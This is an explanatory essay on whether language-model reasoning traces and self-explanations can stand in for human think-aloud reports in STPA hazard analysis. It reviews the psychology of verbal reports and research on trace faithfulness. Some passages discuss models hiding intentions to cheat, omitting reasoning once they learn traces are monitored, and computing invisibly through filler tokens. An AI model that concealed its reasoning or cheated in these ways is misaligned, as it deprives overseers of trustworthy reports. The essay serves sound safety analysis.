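# Chain-of-thought and model self-explanation as substitutes for think-aloud protocols in task analysis

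## What a hazard analyst needs to know about a controller

Hazard analysis is the part of safety engineering that studies how a system could cause harm, ideally before it does. Most systems worth analysing include a decision-maker, such as a pilot, a nurse or a braking computer. To work out how its decisions could go wrong, an analyst needs some account of how the decision-maker reaches them. For ordinary software, the specification and code provide that account. People have no specification or code, so analysts ask them to think aloud while they work or to explain afterwards what they did. Psychologists have argued for decades about the value of these reports.

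Companies now let large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, operate software and equipment as well as write text. No engineer wrote the rule by which such a model picks its next action. But many of these models produce a long passage of apparent reasoning before they act, and they will also answer the question "why did you do that?" This material looks very much like what an analyst collects from a person. How well it can serve the same purpose depends on what the analyst needs to know, which one method of hazard analysis sets out in some detail.

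### The control loop and the four steps

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which grew out of Nancy Leveson's work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts from the idea that a system can cause an accident without any part of it breaking. Leveson and Thomas (2018) use the Mars Polar Lander as an example in their handbook for the method. The spacecraft's software had to shut down the descent engines at touchdown, which was detected by sensors on the landing legs. Deploying the legs also set off the sensors. This was expected behaviour, but the software requirements did not mention it. The software treated the false signal as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface.

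STPA therefore treats safety as a problem of control. A *controller* sends *control actions* to a *controlled process* and gets *feedback* about what the process is doing. The controller has a *control algorithm*, which decides what control actions to provide, and a *process model*, which is the set of beliefs the controller uses to make those decisions. These beliefs cover the process itself and anything else that matters in the system or its surroundings. Feedback updates the process model, though not always correctly. "Belief" is a technical term here that also applies to machines. In software, a belief may be just a stored value for "on the ground". On the lander, the control algorithm (engines off on landing) did what its designers intended, but the process model was wrong.

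The control algorithm and the process model together make up the controller's *decision logic*. The process model contains the controller's beliefs, and the algorithm determines the appropriate actions "given current beliefs" (Thomas, 2018, *A systems-theoretic approach to analyze human-automation interactions*).

An STPA has four steps, and the running example in the handbook is the wheel brakes of an airliner.

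The first step defines the purpose of the analysis. Stakeholders list the losses they want to prevent, such as deaths or aircraft damage, and the analyst lists the hazards, which are system states that will lead to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. For an aircraft, one hazard is coming too close to other objects on the ground, and a more specific version is slowing down too little after landing.

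In the second step the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of control loops stacked by authority. The flight crew sit above a computer called the Brake System Control Unit, which sits above the physical brakes. The computer has an Autobrake function that applies the brakes by itself on landing or when the crew abandon a takeoff. The computer gets feedback from wheel speeds and from switches that register weight on the wheels, among other sources.

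In the third step, the analyst looks for the circumstances in which each control action would be unsafe. A control action can be unsafe in four ways, and Leveson and Thomas claim that this list is provably complete.

| How the control action is unsafe | Wheel-brake example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not provide it | Autobrake does not brake during the landing roll although the crew have armed the system |
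| The controller provides it | Autobrake brakes during a normal takeoff |
| The controller provides it too early, too late or out of order | Autobrake starts braking too long after touchdown |
| The controller stops it too soon or applies it too long | Autobrake stops braking before the aircraft is down to taxi speed |

Braking too weakly, or harder on one side than the other, belongs in the second row because the computer provides the action but gets its size or direction wrong.

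In this step, the analyst must describe an unsafe control action in terms of the actual state of the world, not the controller's belief about it. For example, the analyst should write "Autobrake brakes during a normal takeoff" rather than "Autobrake brakes when it incorrectly believes the aircraft is landing", because the false belief is a cause of the unsafe action, and causes belong to the fourth step. An analyst can therefore complete the first three steps knowing what a controller can do and what it is responsible for, but almost nothing about how it decides.

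That changes in the fourth step, where the analyst identifies *loss scenarios*, which explain why an unsafe control action would occur or why the process would fail to carry out a safe one. Leveson and Thomas give four general reasons for an unsafe control action: the controller could have failed physically, another controller could have sent it an unsafe command, or the fault could lie in its control algorithm or its process model.

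If Autobrake fails to brake on landing, its computer's process model may wrongly show the aircraft as stopped, because the wheel-speed signal can drop to zero for a moment while the anti-skid system is working. Or the model may show the aircraft as still in the air because the touchdown signal never arrived. This can happen if the wheels hydroplane on a wet runway or a crosswind landing produces conflicting air and ground indications. Both cases look the same from outside, but the remedies have little in common. Better handling of the wheel-speed signal won't help if the model shows the aircraft in the air. An analyst who records the wrong scenario is likely to recommend repairing the wrong part.

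### Controllers who are people

Leveson and Thomas apply the same loop to people. A person's process model is usually called a mental model, and the control algorithm may appear as operating procedures or decision-making rules, "but the basic concept is the same". Thomas labels a single diagram of the loop as applicable to both humans and computers. The loop fits one of the handbook's human examples, in which the brakes behave abnormally and the crew see a fault indication for the brake computer, but leave it switched on because their procedures had no instruction to switch it off in that case.

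The example is straightforward because the decision rule was written down. Often it is not, and an appendix to the same handbook is more cautious. A controller that has issued a command may then assume that the command took effect. Engineers can check an automated controller's algorithm to make sure this cannot happen. Leveson and Thomas write that it is harder to rule out with human mental processing, and they strongly recommend bringing in a human factors expert. The concept may be the same for both kinds of controller, but an analyst can get different evidence about each.

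Harrington (2025), in the MIT thesis *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems*, redraws the controller diagram for people. Engineers can program a computer to use every piece of data it receives, but a person cannot take in everything and selects what to attend to. A person's mental models keep changing with training and experience, while a machine's process model may be fixed by its program. The person's current goal replaces the machine's operating mode in the diagram. Two clinicians with identical information about a patient may choose different treatments because one wants to cut costs and the other wants to stay on good terms with a drug company, and the patient's file would not show either goal.

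The best-known attempt to give analysts some help with all this came a few years earlier. Megan France, in *Engineering for humans*, her 2017 thesis at MIT, observed that STPA makes analysts consider how conditions in the system lead to "errors" but offers no extensive guidance on why people behave as they do. Her extension aims to show why an unsafe action may have looked appropriate to the person at the time. France and Thomas (2017), in *Engineering for Humans*, a short conference paper, applied it to the way pilots control an aircraft's pitch when recovering from a stall, with scenarios from the loss of Air France flight 447. The core of the extension is three questions, which Phillips, Rezvani and Rutten (2021), in *Modelling Driver Decisions to Improve Port Traffic Management During Critical Situations*, set out together with their prompts:

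- **How did the operator choose which action to perform?** The prompts ask about goals, conflicts between goals, differences between the operator's goals and the designer's, and the alternatives that were open. They also ask whether the choice was skill-based (a familiar action, perhaps in the wrong place), rule-based, or knowledge-based, meaning reasoned out from a mental model, and how time pressure, fatigue or workload affected it.
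- **What does the operator know or believe about the system?** This covers the state the process is in, how the process behaves ("what will it do next?"), and the environment, including what other controllers are up to.
- **How did the operator come to have their current knowledge or beliefs?** Here the analyst looks at which information stands out, what the operator expects to monitor and does not, and how much effort it takes to get at the rest.

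In STPA's terms, the first question concerns the control algorithm, the second the process model, and the third the feedback and how the person took it in. Phillips and colleagues point out that the three are not really separate, since what an operator believes affects which action they choose. Answering one question therefore tends to partly answer the others.

For example, *STPA Applied to Automotive Automated Parking Assist* (Green, Vernacchia and colleagues, 2016), from a joint General Motors and MIT project that included France and Thomas, analyses a car that parks itself. One unsafe control action is that the driver does not brake when the computer fails to react to an obstacle. Several false beliefs could explain this. The driver may think the parking system is on when it has switched itself off, because they missed the change or did not understand it. They may think the system is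 reacting properly and will brake. They may see the obstacle without realising it is in the car's path.

Green and colleagues then suppose that all these beliefs are correct. The driver knows that the system is on, that it has not reacted and that something is in the way, but still does not brake. The driver may not know that the brake pedal works during automated parking, may have decided to switch the system off instead, or may still be giving it time to act.

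In each of these cases, a data recorder in the car would show no pressure on the pedal. It might also show whether the parking system was on, but it would not distinguish a driver who is waiting from one who thinks the pedal doesn't work. This is the plainest argument for asking people, and it still holds as machines take over more of the work. The project compared four versions of the parking system with increasing automation. Between the least and the most automated version, the number of unsafe control actions rose from 5 to 28 for the computer and from 42 to 44 for the driver.

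Accident analysis has the same difficulty. Thomas fills in the control loop for the pilot flying Asiana flight 214, which crashed at San Francisco in 2013. The unsafe action was to pitch up at low airspeed with the engines at idle. His entry for the control algorithm is a rule to pitch up when a go-around (an abandoned landing) is needed in manual flight. His entry for the process model is the belief that the autothrottle, which sets engine power, would "wake up" and add thrust by itself, although it was in a mode in which it would not. Flight recorders can show the pitch command and the idle thrust, but not what the pilot believed the autothrottle would do. An analyst has to get that from the pilot's own account or infer it.

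France is among those who question how literally to take an entry under "control algorithm" when the controller is a person. As Phillips and colleagues relay it, she noted that no internal algorithm can explain human decision-making, which is affected by emotions, fatigue, ideas about the past and the future, and the intentions of other people. This is a conceptual caveat and not an experimental result, but it seems to conflict with "the basic concept is the same". The two positions are compatible if a person's control algorithm is the analyst's description of what this operator tends to do under given beliefs and goals, good enough for finding hazards. In that case even a perfectly honest operator cannot recite the algorithm, because no such description exists in their head. They can report what they were trying to do, what they took to be the case and what they noticed, and the analyst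 infers the rule from that.

### Task analysis and the verbal report

*Task analysis*, the systematic description of how a task is done, is an older way of collecting such material than STPA. In Harrington's basic procedure, the analyst identifies the main goal and the steps that lead to it, then keeps splitting the steps until there is enough detail. The steps are often points where the person's choice depends on context. The analyst has to judge how much detail is enough. A hospital can leave "connect the IV" as one step if it wants to know how many clinicians a surgical preparation needs, but it may have to split that step if it wants to find hazards.

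*Cognitive task analysis* covers the judgements, decisions and knowledge behind the visible steps of a task. It is the branch of task analysis closest to what the fourth step of an STPA needs. Harrington says that task analysis of any kind works best on repetitive tasks with defined steps, and rarely works well for managers, whose work does not follow the same steps each time.

Much of what a cognitive task analysis contains comes out of people's mouths, and there are three main ways to get it.

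In a *think-aloud protocol*, a person says their thoughts aloud while doing the task, and the analyst records them. The analyst asks the person to voice their thoughts without explaining them. The driver in the self-parking car might say "it's slowing... no, it isn't... there's the bollard". The case for the method rests largely on a theory by the psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon about which thoughts people can put into words without disturbing those thoughts. One worry is that talking changes how the person does the task, an effect psychologists call *reactivity*.

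A *retrospective report* is a person's account, given after a task, of what they thought while doing it. It can't disturb the task, which is already over, but it depends on memory, and by then the person knows how things turned out. A driver who has just hit the bollard, for example, has reason to remember having trusted the system, and may do so without being dishonest.

In a *structured interview*, the analyst asks prepared questions about a particular incident or about the work in general. France's three questions and their prompts would serve as a script. The analyst can ask about things that nobody volunteers while parking a car, such as which goals usually take priority when they conflict. But the analyst also asks for reasons and generalisations, which the think-aloud instructions deliberately exclude, and the wording of a question can suggest an answer.

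With all three, the analyst wants to know whether the report matches the thinking it describes, which psychologists call *veridicality*. Even a willing and careful speaker may not report their thinking accurately. Harrington describes human information processing as mostly subconscious, and Leveson and Thomas allow that people may update their mental models partly without awareness. France's third question, how the operator came by their beliefs, concerns this part of the process. An operator can probably say "I thought it was still on", but will find it much harder to report why they didn't notice the warning light.

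### When the controller is a language model

A language model is a neural network that produces text one piece at a time, each piece depending on all the text before it. When a developer connects it to tools, some of that text becomes commands, such as to run a program, send a message, or open a valve. The results come back to the model as more text. This is a control loop in STPA's sense, and the first three steps of the method apply to it unchanged.

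The fourth step is harder. The model learned its behaviour in training, during which an automatic procedure adjusted billions of numerical parameters until the outputs scored well. Developers write the training procedure and the instructions that the model receives with each task, and some of them publish long documents about how they want their models to behave. For an analyst, these are roughly equivalent to cockpit procedures, because they state what the controller ought to do. They don't contain the rule by which the network turns a particular input into a particular action, and no designer has specified that rule.

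Leveson and Thomas trace flaws in a control algorithm to three sources: someone implemented the specified algorithm wrongly, the specification was flawed, or it became inadequate as things changed. All three assume a specified algorithm. An analyst can still find a mismatch between a language model's instructions and its actions, but there is no faulty line of code behind it. The process model is no easier to find, since nobody declared a variable for "the valve is open". In these respects the language model resembles Harrington's human controller more than her technical one. It receives all of its input, but nobody programmed which parts would affect its actions.

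A model is easier to study than a person in at least one way. An analyst with access to the same version of the model can run it again from the same starting point, change one line of the input, and see whether the action changes. This test isn't possible with the Asiana pilot, because nobody can recreate his approach exactly with only one callout changed.

A *reasoning trace*, also called a chain of thought, is text that a language model writes before its answer or action. It corresponds to the think-aloud protocol in human reports. A *self-explanation* is the model's answer when someone asks it, usually afterwards, why it decided as it did. It corresponds to the retrospective report, or to an interview if the analyst keeps asking questions. Some developers show users a summary in place of the raw trace, and an analyst should not treat the summary as the trace itself.

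A chain-of-thought trace is part of the input that produces the controller's action, because each piece of output depends on all the text before it. The action may depend heavily on the trace, as the answer to a long multiplication depends on the figures written on scrap paper. It may also depend very little on the trace, if it comes mainly from something in the original input that the trace omits. A self-explanation written after the action cannot have contributed to it. The parallel with think-aloud is weak here because people who think aloud are instructed to voice thoughts they would have anyway, whereas a trace takes whatever form training gave it, and removing it may remove part of the controller's means of deciding.

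*Faithfulness*, the counterpart of veridicality, is the degree to which a trace or self-explanation matches the factors that produced the model's output. *Plausibility* is how convincing the text is to a human reader. A text can have either property without the other.

Suppose a language model runs the cooling plant of a large building and fails to start a second chiller as the temperature climbs. The explanation in its trace is that one chiller is enough because the forecast shows cooler air within the hour. Someone reruns the case without the forecast, and the model still leaves the second chiller off. They then restore the forecast and delete the instruction to keep electricity costs down, and the model starts the chiller. On that evidence, the trace was unfaithful. An analyst who accepted its plausible explanation would write a loss scenario about an inadequate process model and recommend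 a better weather feed, which would not remove the hazard. The problem is how the model weighs cost against temperature, which belongs under the control algorithm.

Language models learn from a large body of human writing, much of it people explaining what they did, so an analyst should expect their explanations to be at least plausible. Readers are easily satisfied that an explanation is plausible. Harrington remarks that engineers often think they can spot design flaws that affect people without any training in human factors, because they are people themselves, and that this has not proved to be so. An explanation that sounds like what a sensible operator would say appeals to the same confidence. An analyst can judge plausibility from the text alone, but judging faithfulness requires a comparison with something outside the text, such as the rerun with the forecast removed. Where no comparison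 is possible, the analyst has to rely on a theory of when reports can be trusted.

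## Theories of when a report reflects the process

The best-known theory of when people's reports reflect their thought processes is the one behind the think-aloud method. Ericsson and Simon proposed it in a 1980 article, *Verbal Reports as Data*, and developed it in their book *Protocol Analysis* (1984, revised 1993). The nearest counterpart for language models is an argument based on the network's architecture.

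### What people can put into words

Short-term memory holds the few things a person is attending to, such as a number they have just read or the next step in a plan. Ericsson and Simon argue that people can report these things directly because they already have them in mind. To report anything else, people must guess or search long-term memory, which may turn up the wrong thing. *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* (Ericsson and Simon, 1998) describes thinking as a series of thoughts with processing in between. A person can voice the thoughts but not the processing that led from one to the next.

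Their example is someone multiplying 24 by 36 in their head, who might say "carry the 2", "fourteen", "one forty four" and "seven twenty". A listener can reconstruct most of the calculation from this: six times 24 is 144, and thirty times 24 is 720. The person does not say how they knew that six fours are 24, because they remembered it and no intermediate step came to mind.

The theory has three levels of verbalisation. At Level 1, a person says aloud a thought that is already in words, such as a phone number they are repeating to themselves. At Level 2, the thought is in another form, such as a mental picture of where a pipe runs, and the person has to put it into words. This may slow them down, but it doesn't draw their attention to anything new, so the same thoughts should follow in the same order. At Level 3, the person explains their thoughts or reports only thoughts of a particular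 kind. This makes them think about things the task did not require, which can change what they do next.

Think-aloud instructions ask only for Levels 1 and 2. According to Ericsson and Simon, people who explain themselves have to unpack condensed thoughts, clarify what they are referring to, and correct themselves when they are hard to follow. This pushes them towards orderly methods that are easy to describe, and their performance often changes, mostly for the better. Even an improvement is a problem for a hazard analyst, because an operator who explains every step may catch a mistake they would have made in silence. Ericsson and Simon found no such change in the sequence of thoughts when people only voiced them. Experiments on reactivity have since tested this claim further.

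Practice removes steps from the report because people stop thinking about them. A learner driver thinks about the clutch and can mention it, but an experienced driver changes gear without thinking about it. Experts still have plenty to report, and Ericsson and Simon point to studies in which they voiced a good deal of planning and evaluation while thinking aloud. An analyst can therefore expect to hear an experienced operator's plans, but probably not how they recognised the situation.

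On this theory, a report should match the thinking if it meets these conditions:

- The thought came to the person's attention at the time.
- The person reports it while it is still in short-term memory, or soon enough afterwards to recall it. Retrospective reports work best after a short task, and when the question is about that occasion and not about how the person usually works.
- The person voices thoughts without explaining them. People are so used to explaining themselves, students especially, that Ericsson and Simon recommend warm-up exercises such as the multiplication.
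- The person can keep their attention on the task and isn't speaking for an audience. A doctor who voiced every possible diagnosis during an examination would frighten the patient. Researchers can get round this by moving the task elsewhere, as Adriaan de Groot did when he gave chess experts positions from unfamiliar games and asked them to choose a move.

Answers to "why did you do that?" often fail to meet these conditions, because the person may never have noticed the true cause. They can then only infer a reason, which is how the theory accounts for the plausible but wrong explanations that Nisbett and Wilson described in 1977.

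A valid report can still be incomplete. Ericsson and Simon say that think-aloud protocols often leave out much of the knowledge and processing behind a successful performance. To address this, they use a task analysis to list the different ways someone with the participant's knowledge could have done the task. The protocol then helps the analyst choose among them. A hazard analyst could likewise list candidate loss scenarios beforehand and check what the operator says against each.

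### Why a language model may have to write things down

Suppose five drums of chemicals stand in five numbered bays, and a log lists every time workers swapped two of them. A language model that controls a loading arm must determine which drum is now in bay 1. It can't process the swaps separately, because the effect of each one depends on where the earlier swaps left the drums.

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*. To produce each token (a piece of text), a transformer passes all the text so far through a fixed number of layers. Each layer can work on the whole text at once, but it can only use results from the layers below it. The number of layers therefore limits how many steps can build on one another. A longer log gives the network more text to process in parallel, but it doesn't add layers.

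An idealised network could shorten the work by combining eight swaps into four double moves in one layer, those into two in the next, and those into the final result in a third. But this method needs another layer every time the log doubles in length, so a long enough log will need more layers than the network has. The model can avoid this limit by writing down where the drums stand after each swap, then reading this back as new input and starting again from the bottom layer. Each stage then needs only the last arrangement and the next swap. In STPA's terms, this puts part of the controller's process model in writing, where an analyst can read it.

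*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that how much a transformer gains from writing out steps depends on how the number of steps grows with the length of the input.

| Written steps before the answer | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve, a class known as TC⁰ |
| Proportional to the logarithm of the input length | Slightly more at most, and still not whether one point in a network of one-way links can be reached from another |
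| Proportional to the input length | Anything a finite-state machine can do, which includes tracking the drums |
| A polynomial in the input length | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The limits in this table rest partly on unproved conjectures in complexity theory that most specialists believe. The gains assume a slightly idealised transformer.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, proved a similar result for evaluating arithmetic expressions. Under one of the same conjectures, a transformer with any fixed number of layers cannot always give the answer directly once expressions are long enough, unless the network becomes impractically large. A transformer with only five layers can do it if it writes out the working line by line in ordinary mathematical notation. The difficulty comes from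 the order of the steps rather than their number. Writing out the steps gives the network an "effective depth" that grows with the length of the working.

Both of these papers are about what some transformer could do with ideal parameters. *Ceiling of a Task*, a recent preprint (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026), gives limits for any transformer, regardless of training. He and colleagues tested small models on a puzzle much like the drums, in which a sequence of rotations leaves an object in one of 60 orientations. Without writing anything, models with two, four and eight layers could follow about 8, 30 and 110 rotations. Models that wrote the running result were correct at every length up to 128. When the researchers replaced that text with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, close to the 1.7% expected from guessing.

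They also gave the puzzle in words to Qwen3-32B, a much larger open-weight model. It solved 62% of four-rotation problems with its full trace and at most 3% without it. The model should have more than enough layers to compute four rotations, so a model may in practice need its trace on much shorter problems than the proofs imply.

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a joint paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) use this argument to make a case for reading traces. They give two reasons why reasoning might appear in a trace. The first is *necessity*, where the task is too hard for the model to do without writing, so the trace has to serve as its working memory. The second is *propensity*, where the model could manage without the trace but tends to write its reasoning down anyway. Reasoning written out of propensity can still help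 an analyst, but training could remove the tendency, or a model might stop writing its reasoning down if it learns that someone reads its traces. Korbak and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much of the misbehaviour found in traces so far appeared there by necessity.

### What the argument leaves open

The proofs don't cover what the written tokens mean to a reader. A model could use an ordinary English word for each of the 120 possible arrangements of five drums and track the drums perfectly while appearing to write nonsense. He and colleagues note that their theorems hold whether or not the trace is readable or faithful. Korbak and colleagues accept this too, but expect current models to use words roughly as people do, because those models learned from human text. That expectation is reasonable for today's models but might not hold after much heavier training that rewards only the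 final answer.

A model can also make progress on a problem while writing text unrelated to it. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained a small four-layer transformer to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero. It could not learn to answer immediately, but it reached 100% accuracy when a row of dots separated the question from the answer. The dots gave the network extra positions for computation, so it could add a different pair of items at each dot, in parallel, and then look for a third item that brought the sum to zero.

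The serial argument still holds, because the dots never change and so carry no result back to the bottom layer. They help with work that the network can split up and do in parallel, but would not help with a long enough list of drum swaps. Pfau and colleagues also found it hard to teach a model to use the dots. Their model learned only from worked examples that already split the problem into parallel parts, and commercial models of the time gained nothing from filler.

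Newer models gain from filler text without special training. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025), the AI safety group Redwood Research had Claude Opus 4.5 answer fairly easy competition maths problems without writing out its reasoning. Its score rose from 45% to 51% when the prompt included a meaningless count ("1 2 3 ...") before the answer. The group also found large gains for the most capable models on questions that link two or three facts.

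Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, examined the internal states of two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, as they did this. On small systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61%. An automated method recovered 82% to 94% of the intermediate values from the internal states at the filler positions across the four kinds of task. The answers depended on these states, because when Brauer and colleagues copied them from one question to another, the model's answer often changed, sometimes to the answer for the question the states came from.

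This is a problem for anyone who reads only the text. Pfau and colleagues point out that repeating the question back to the user could serve as filler, just as dots do. A trace that opens by restating the situation may therefore give the model room for work that its words do not describe. But Brauer and colleagues also compared the filler runs with runs in which DeepSeek V3 wrote out its working. In those, each intermediate value appeared inside the network just before the model wrote it down. On these simple problems, at least, the written steps corresponded to something the model was computing at the time.

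Many decisions are easy enough for a model to make without a trace. *To CoT or Not to CoT*, a review of over 100 papers with new tests of 14 models, reports that a trace helped mainly with maths and logic. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the models did almost as well without one unless the question or response contained an equals sign. Those were older models, and newer ones can do more without a trace. Redwood Research estimated that Opus 4.5, without a trace, could solve half of the maths problems that would take a skilled student 3.5 minutes, and that this time had been doubling every nine months. The human times are the model's own estimates, so the trend is rough.

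A control decision such as whether to start a second chiller, given a temperature and a forecast, probably fits in a single pass through the model's layers. The serial argument then gives no assurance that anything in the trace affected the decision. It gives more assurance when a controller has to work out from a long series of readings which of several valves is stuck.

The argument also depends on the design of the network. Some models feed a vector of numbers back into the network where an ordinary model would write a token, or run the same layers repeatedly before answering. He and colleagues show that a fixed number of these hidden steps does not remove the old limit. If the number grows with the size of the problem, the hidden steps can replace the written trace, and the model could follow a long list of swaps without writing anything. An analyst who relies on the serial argument therefore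 needs to know which kind of model produced the trace.

### The case against the trace as an explanation

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that a trace is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding how a model reached its answer. They were responding to researchers who present their work as interpretable because it uses traces. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought do this. Of 27 papers on autonomous vehicles, 17 made a similar claim. They imagine a self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign, while the trace reports no obstacles ahead. Engineers who believed the trace would look for the fault in the wrong place.

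Barez and colleagues consider a trace faithful only if its reasoning is sound, its stated reasons affect the answer, and it discloses all the relevant causes. They doubt that transformers can meet the last requirement, because a network works along many paths at once and a text can describe only one. Asked for 24 ÷ 3, a model may recall the answer, recognise 24 from the eight times table and carry out the division, all in parallel, and then write out only a long division. If several paths lead to the same answer, removing the one that the trace describes may not change the answer. They concede that much of the evidence for this comes from smaller models.

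Barez and colleagues also present counterarguments, including that an explanation can be useful even if the model didn't use it. For example, a doctor can check a diagnosis against textbook reasoning however the model arrived at it. That helps a doctor who wants to know whether the diagnosis is right, but it is little use to a hazard analyst, who needs to know what the model will do with the next patient.

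The more serious reply is that on hard tasks the trace is part of the computation, not just a description of it. Barez and colleagues accept that models often fail such tasks without a trace, but said in 2025 that direct evidence was limited. Results from He and colleagues have since made the reply much stronger, at least for puzzles with a known structure. Others reject the standard itself. Korbak and colleagues say that a trace need not represent the whole process to be worth monitoring. According to Brauer and colleagues, Emmons and colleagues propose focusing on monitorability, and argue that models cannot easily hide what they are doing from a monitor when the task requires a trace.

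The two sides differ more in tone than in substance. The serial argument implies that a model needs no trace for a problem as simple as 24 ÷ 3. But Barez and colleagues are right about a problem that remains when tasks are hard. A model needs to write down the intermediate results of a long computation, but other things can also influence its decision. The model with the loading arm may have to write down where every drum stands. It may then choose which drum to move first because of a line in its instructions about saving time, a choice it can make in a single pass. The trace would be accurate about the drums but omit the reason for the choice. On this reasoning, a trace is safer evidence for the parts of a process model that take many steps to work out than for how the control algorithm weighs one goal against another.

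### Comparing the two theories

| | Person thinking aloud | Model writing a trace |
|---|---|---|
| What the report draws on | Thoughts in short-term memory | Text that the model itself uses as a memory, at least on hard tasks |
| What has to appear | Nothing, since people can do the task in silence | Intermediate results that the layers cannot reach in one pass, though possibly in unreadable form |
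| What tends to be missing | Practised steps, and the processing between thoughts | Anything that one pass can handle, including many influences on a choice |
| What reporting does to the task | Slows it at most, if the person only voices thoughts | Makes hard tasks possible |
| What turns the report into an explanation for others | An audience, or a request for reasons | Training that rewards how the trace looks |
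| Who controls the conditions | The analyst, through instructions and setting | Mostly the developer, through training and design |

People's reports tend to leave out steps that practice has made routine, and models' reports similarly leave out work done in a single pass. A person's routine steps drop out over years of practice, and an analyst can compare a novice with an expert to see which are missing. A model's reports can lose more steps as soon as the developer releases a new version that needs less writing for the same job.

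The last two rows of the table matter most in practice. Training determines the form of a trace, so its value as a report depends on what the developer rewarded.

Developers train most reasoning models by scoring only the final answer, not the trace. Korbak and colleagues note that such a trace can contain things the model has learned to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to cheat. In this respect it resembles speech with nobody listening, which Ericsson and Simon's warm-up exercises try to produce in people. But developers may also reward traces for being short, inoffensive or in a certain style. Training can also change traces unintentionally. For example, the same parameters produce the trace and the answer, so training the answer to look good affects the trace too. A trace shaped in either way is closer to Level 3, an account that suits its audience.

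An analyst can give every operator the same think-aloud instructions and stop anyone who starts to explain. Telling a model to "just think aloud" has no comparable effect, because the instruction is only input to a network that training has already shaped. The analyst would have to ask the developer what the training rewarded, and ask again for each new version of the model.

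## Experiments that plant a known cause

To test a report directly, an experimenter has to know something that influenced the decision. The simplest way to know this is to add a factor to the situation and show that it shifts the decisions of people or models. The experimenter then checks whether their reports mention the factor. A report that omits a factor that changed the decision has missed a cause. Much of the argument over these experiments is about whether the factor actually changed the decisions the experimenters counted.

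### People who did not name the cause

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe the best-known examples in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. Posing as consumer researchers in a shop, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When the interviewers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position. When they asked directly whether position could have mattered, virtually everyone denied it. A study in which 378 people judged four different nightgowns also found a position effect.

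In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. The word pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers (here "Tide") from 10% to 20% on average. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box. When the experimenters asked about the pairs directly, about a third of the students agreed that the words had probably affected them, but these answers were a poor guide to the pairs' actual effect. For some words nobody reported an influence, and for others more than twice as many students reported one as the pairs could have influenced.

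People also named causes that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some students read a version without the description of the baby's messy crib. Removing the description made no detectable difference to the passage's emotional impact, but 86% of the students who read the description said it had increased the impact. For a hazard analyst, this error is at least as bad as an omission, because it leads the analyst to build a loss scenario around something harmless.

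Nisbett and Wilson argue that when people give a cause for their behaviour, they infer it rather than observe it. They use theories they share with everyone else to judge which features of the situation would plausibly have produced the behaviour. If the true cause happens to be plausible, the report will be correct, but an outsider could have made the same guess.

Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this. Participants read a file about a woman applying for a job as a crisis counsellor. The experimenters varied five facts about her, including whether she was attractive, whether she had excellent academic credentials and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Participants rated her on four qualities and said how each fact had affected each rating. Other people, who never saw the file, estimated how facts like these would affect their own judgments.

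| Quality rated | Participants' reports compared with the real effects | Participants' reports compared with outsiders' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Likeability | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The figures are correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Participants were right about intelligence, where everyone knows that good credentials count, and so were the outsiders. Both groups were wrong about the other three qualities in much the same way. Nisbett and Wilson therefore propose a stricter test of self-knowledge, in which a report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess from a general description. Under this test, an analyst learns very little about a particular decision from an operator's explanation that any colleague could have offered without being there.

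### Objections to the human studies

Smith and Miller replied in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report, and that several of the studies used inappropriate statistical tests. They reanalysed the job-applicant study and found clear evidence that participants had some access to what had influenced them. One weakness is that each correlation compares only five pairs of averages, one for each fact about the applicant. The averages can show whether the group was right about the coffee, but not whether the participants it influenced most were the ones who reported its influence.

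The stocking study has a related problem, although it doesn't rely on those correlations. Each shopper chose only once, and about a quarter of them would have chosen the rightmost pair even if position had no effect. Position clearly influenced the group, but nobody can tell which shoppers were wrong to deny that it influenced them. Similarly, if the word pairs raised the rate of expected answers from 10% to 20%, about half of the students who gave those answers would have given them without the pairs.

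Ericsson and Simon object to asking people why they made a choice, because people can recall only what they noticed. A shopper who never thought "this is the pair on the right" can only guess at the reason. Nisbett and Wilson accept part of this. They say that their studies do not prove people could never be accurate, and that interrupting people during the process, or alerting them beforehand, might produce better reports. Their evidence is about questions asked seconds or minutes after a decision, which still covers a good deal of accident investigation. Shoppers told to think aloud might have avoided inventing a reason, but they would probably not have mentioned position.

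Position may have affected the choice only indirectly. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that shoppers tend to look along a row from left to right and put off choosing what they see first. If so, position determined the order of inspection, and shoppers chose by comparing each pair with the ones before. A shopper who said "this pair seemed a little better" could have been describing that comparison correctly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article on the stocking case, argues that sceptical readings of it misidentify what introspection is supposed to be about. Nisbett and Wilson also concede that their planted factors may often have been necessary but not sufficient for a response, and that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

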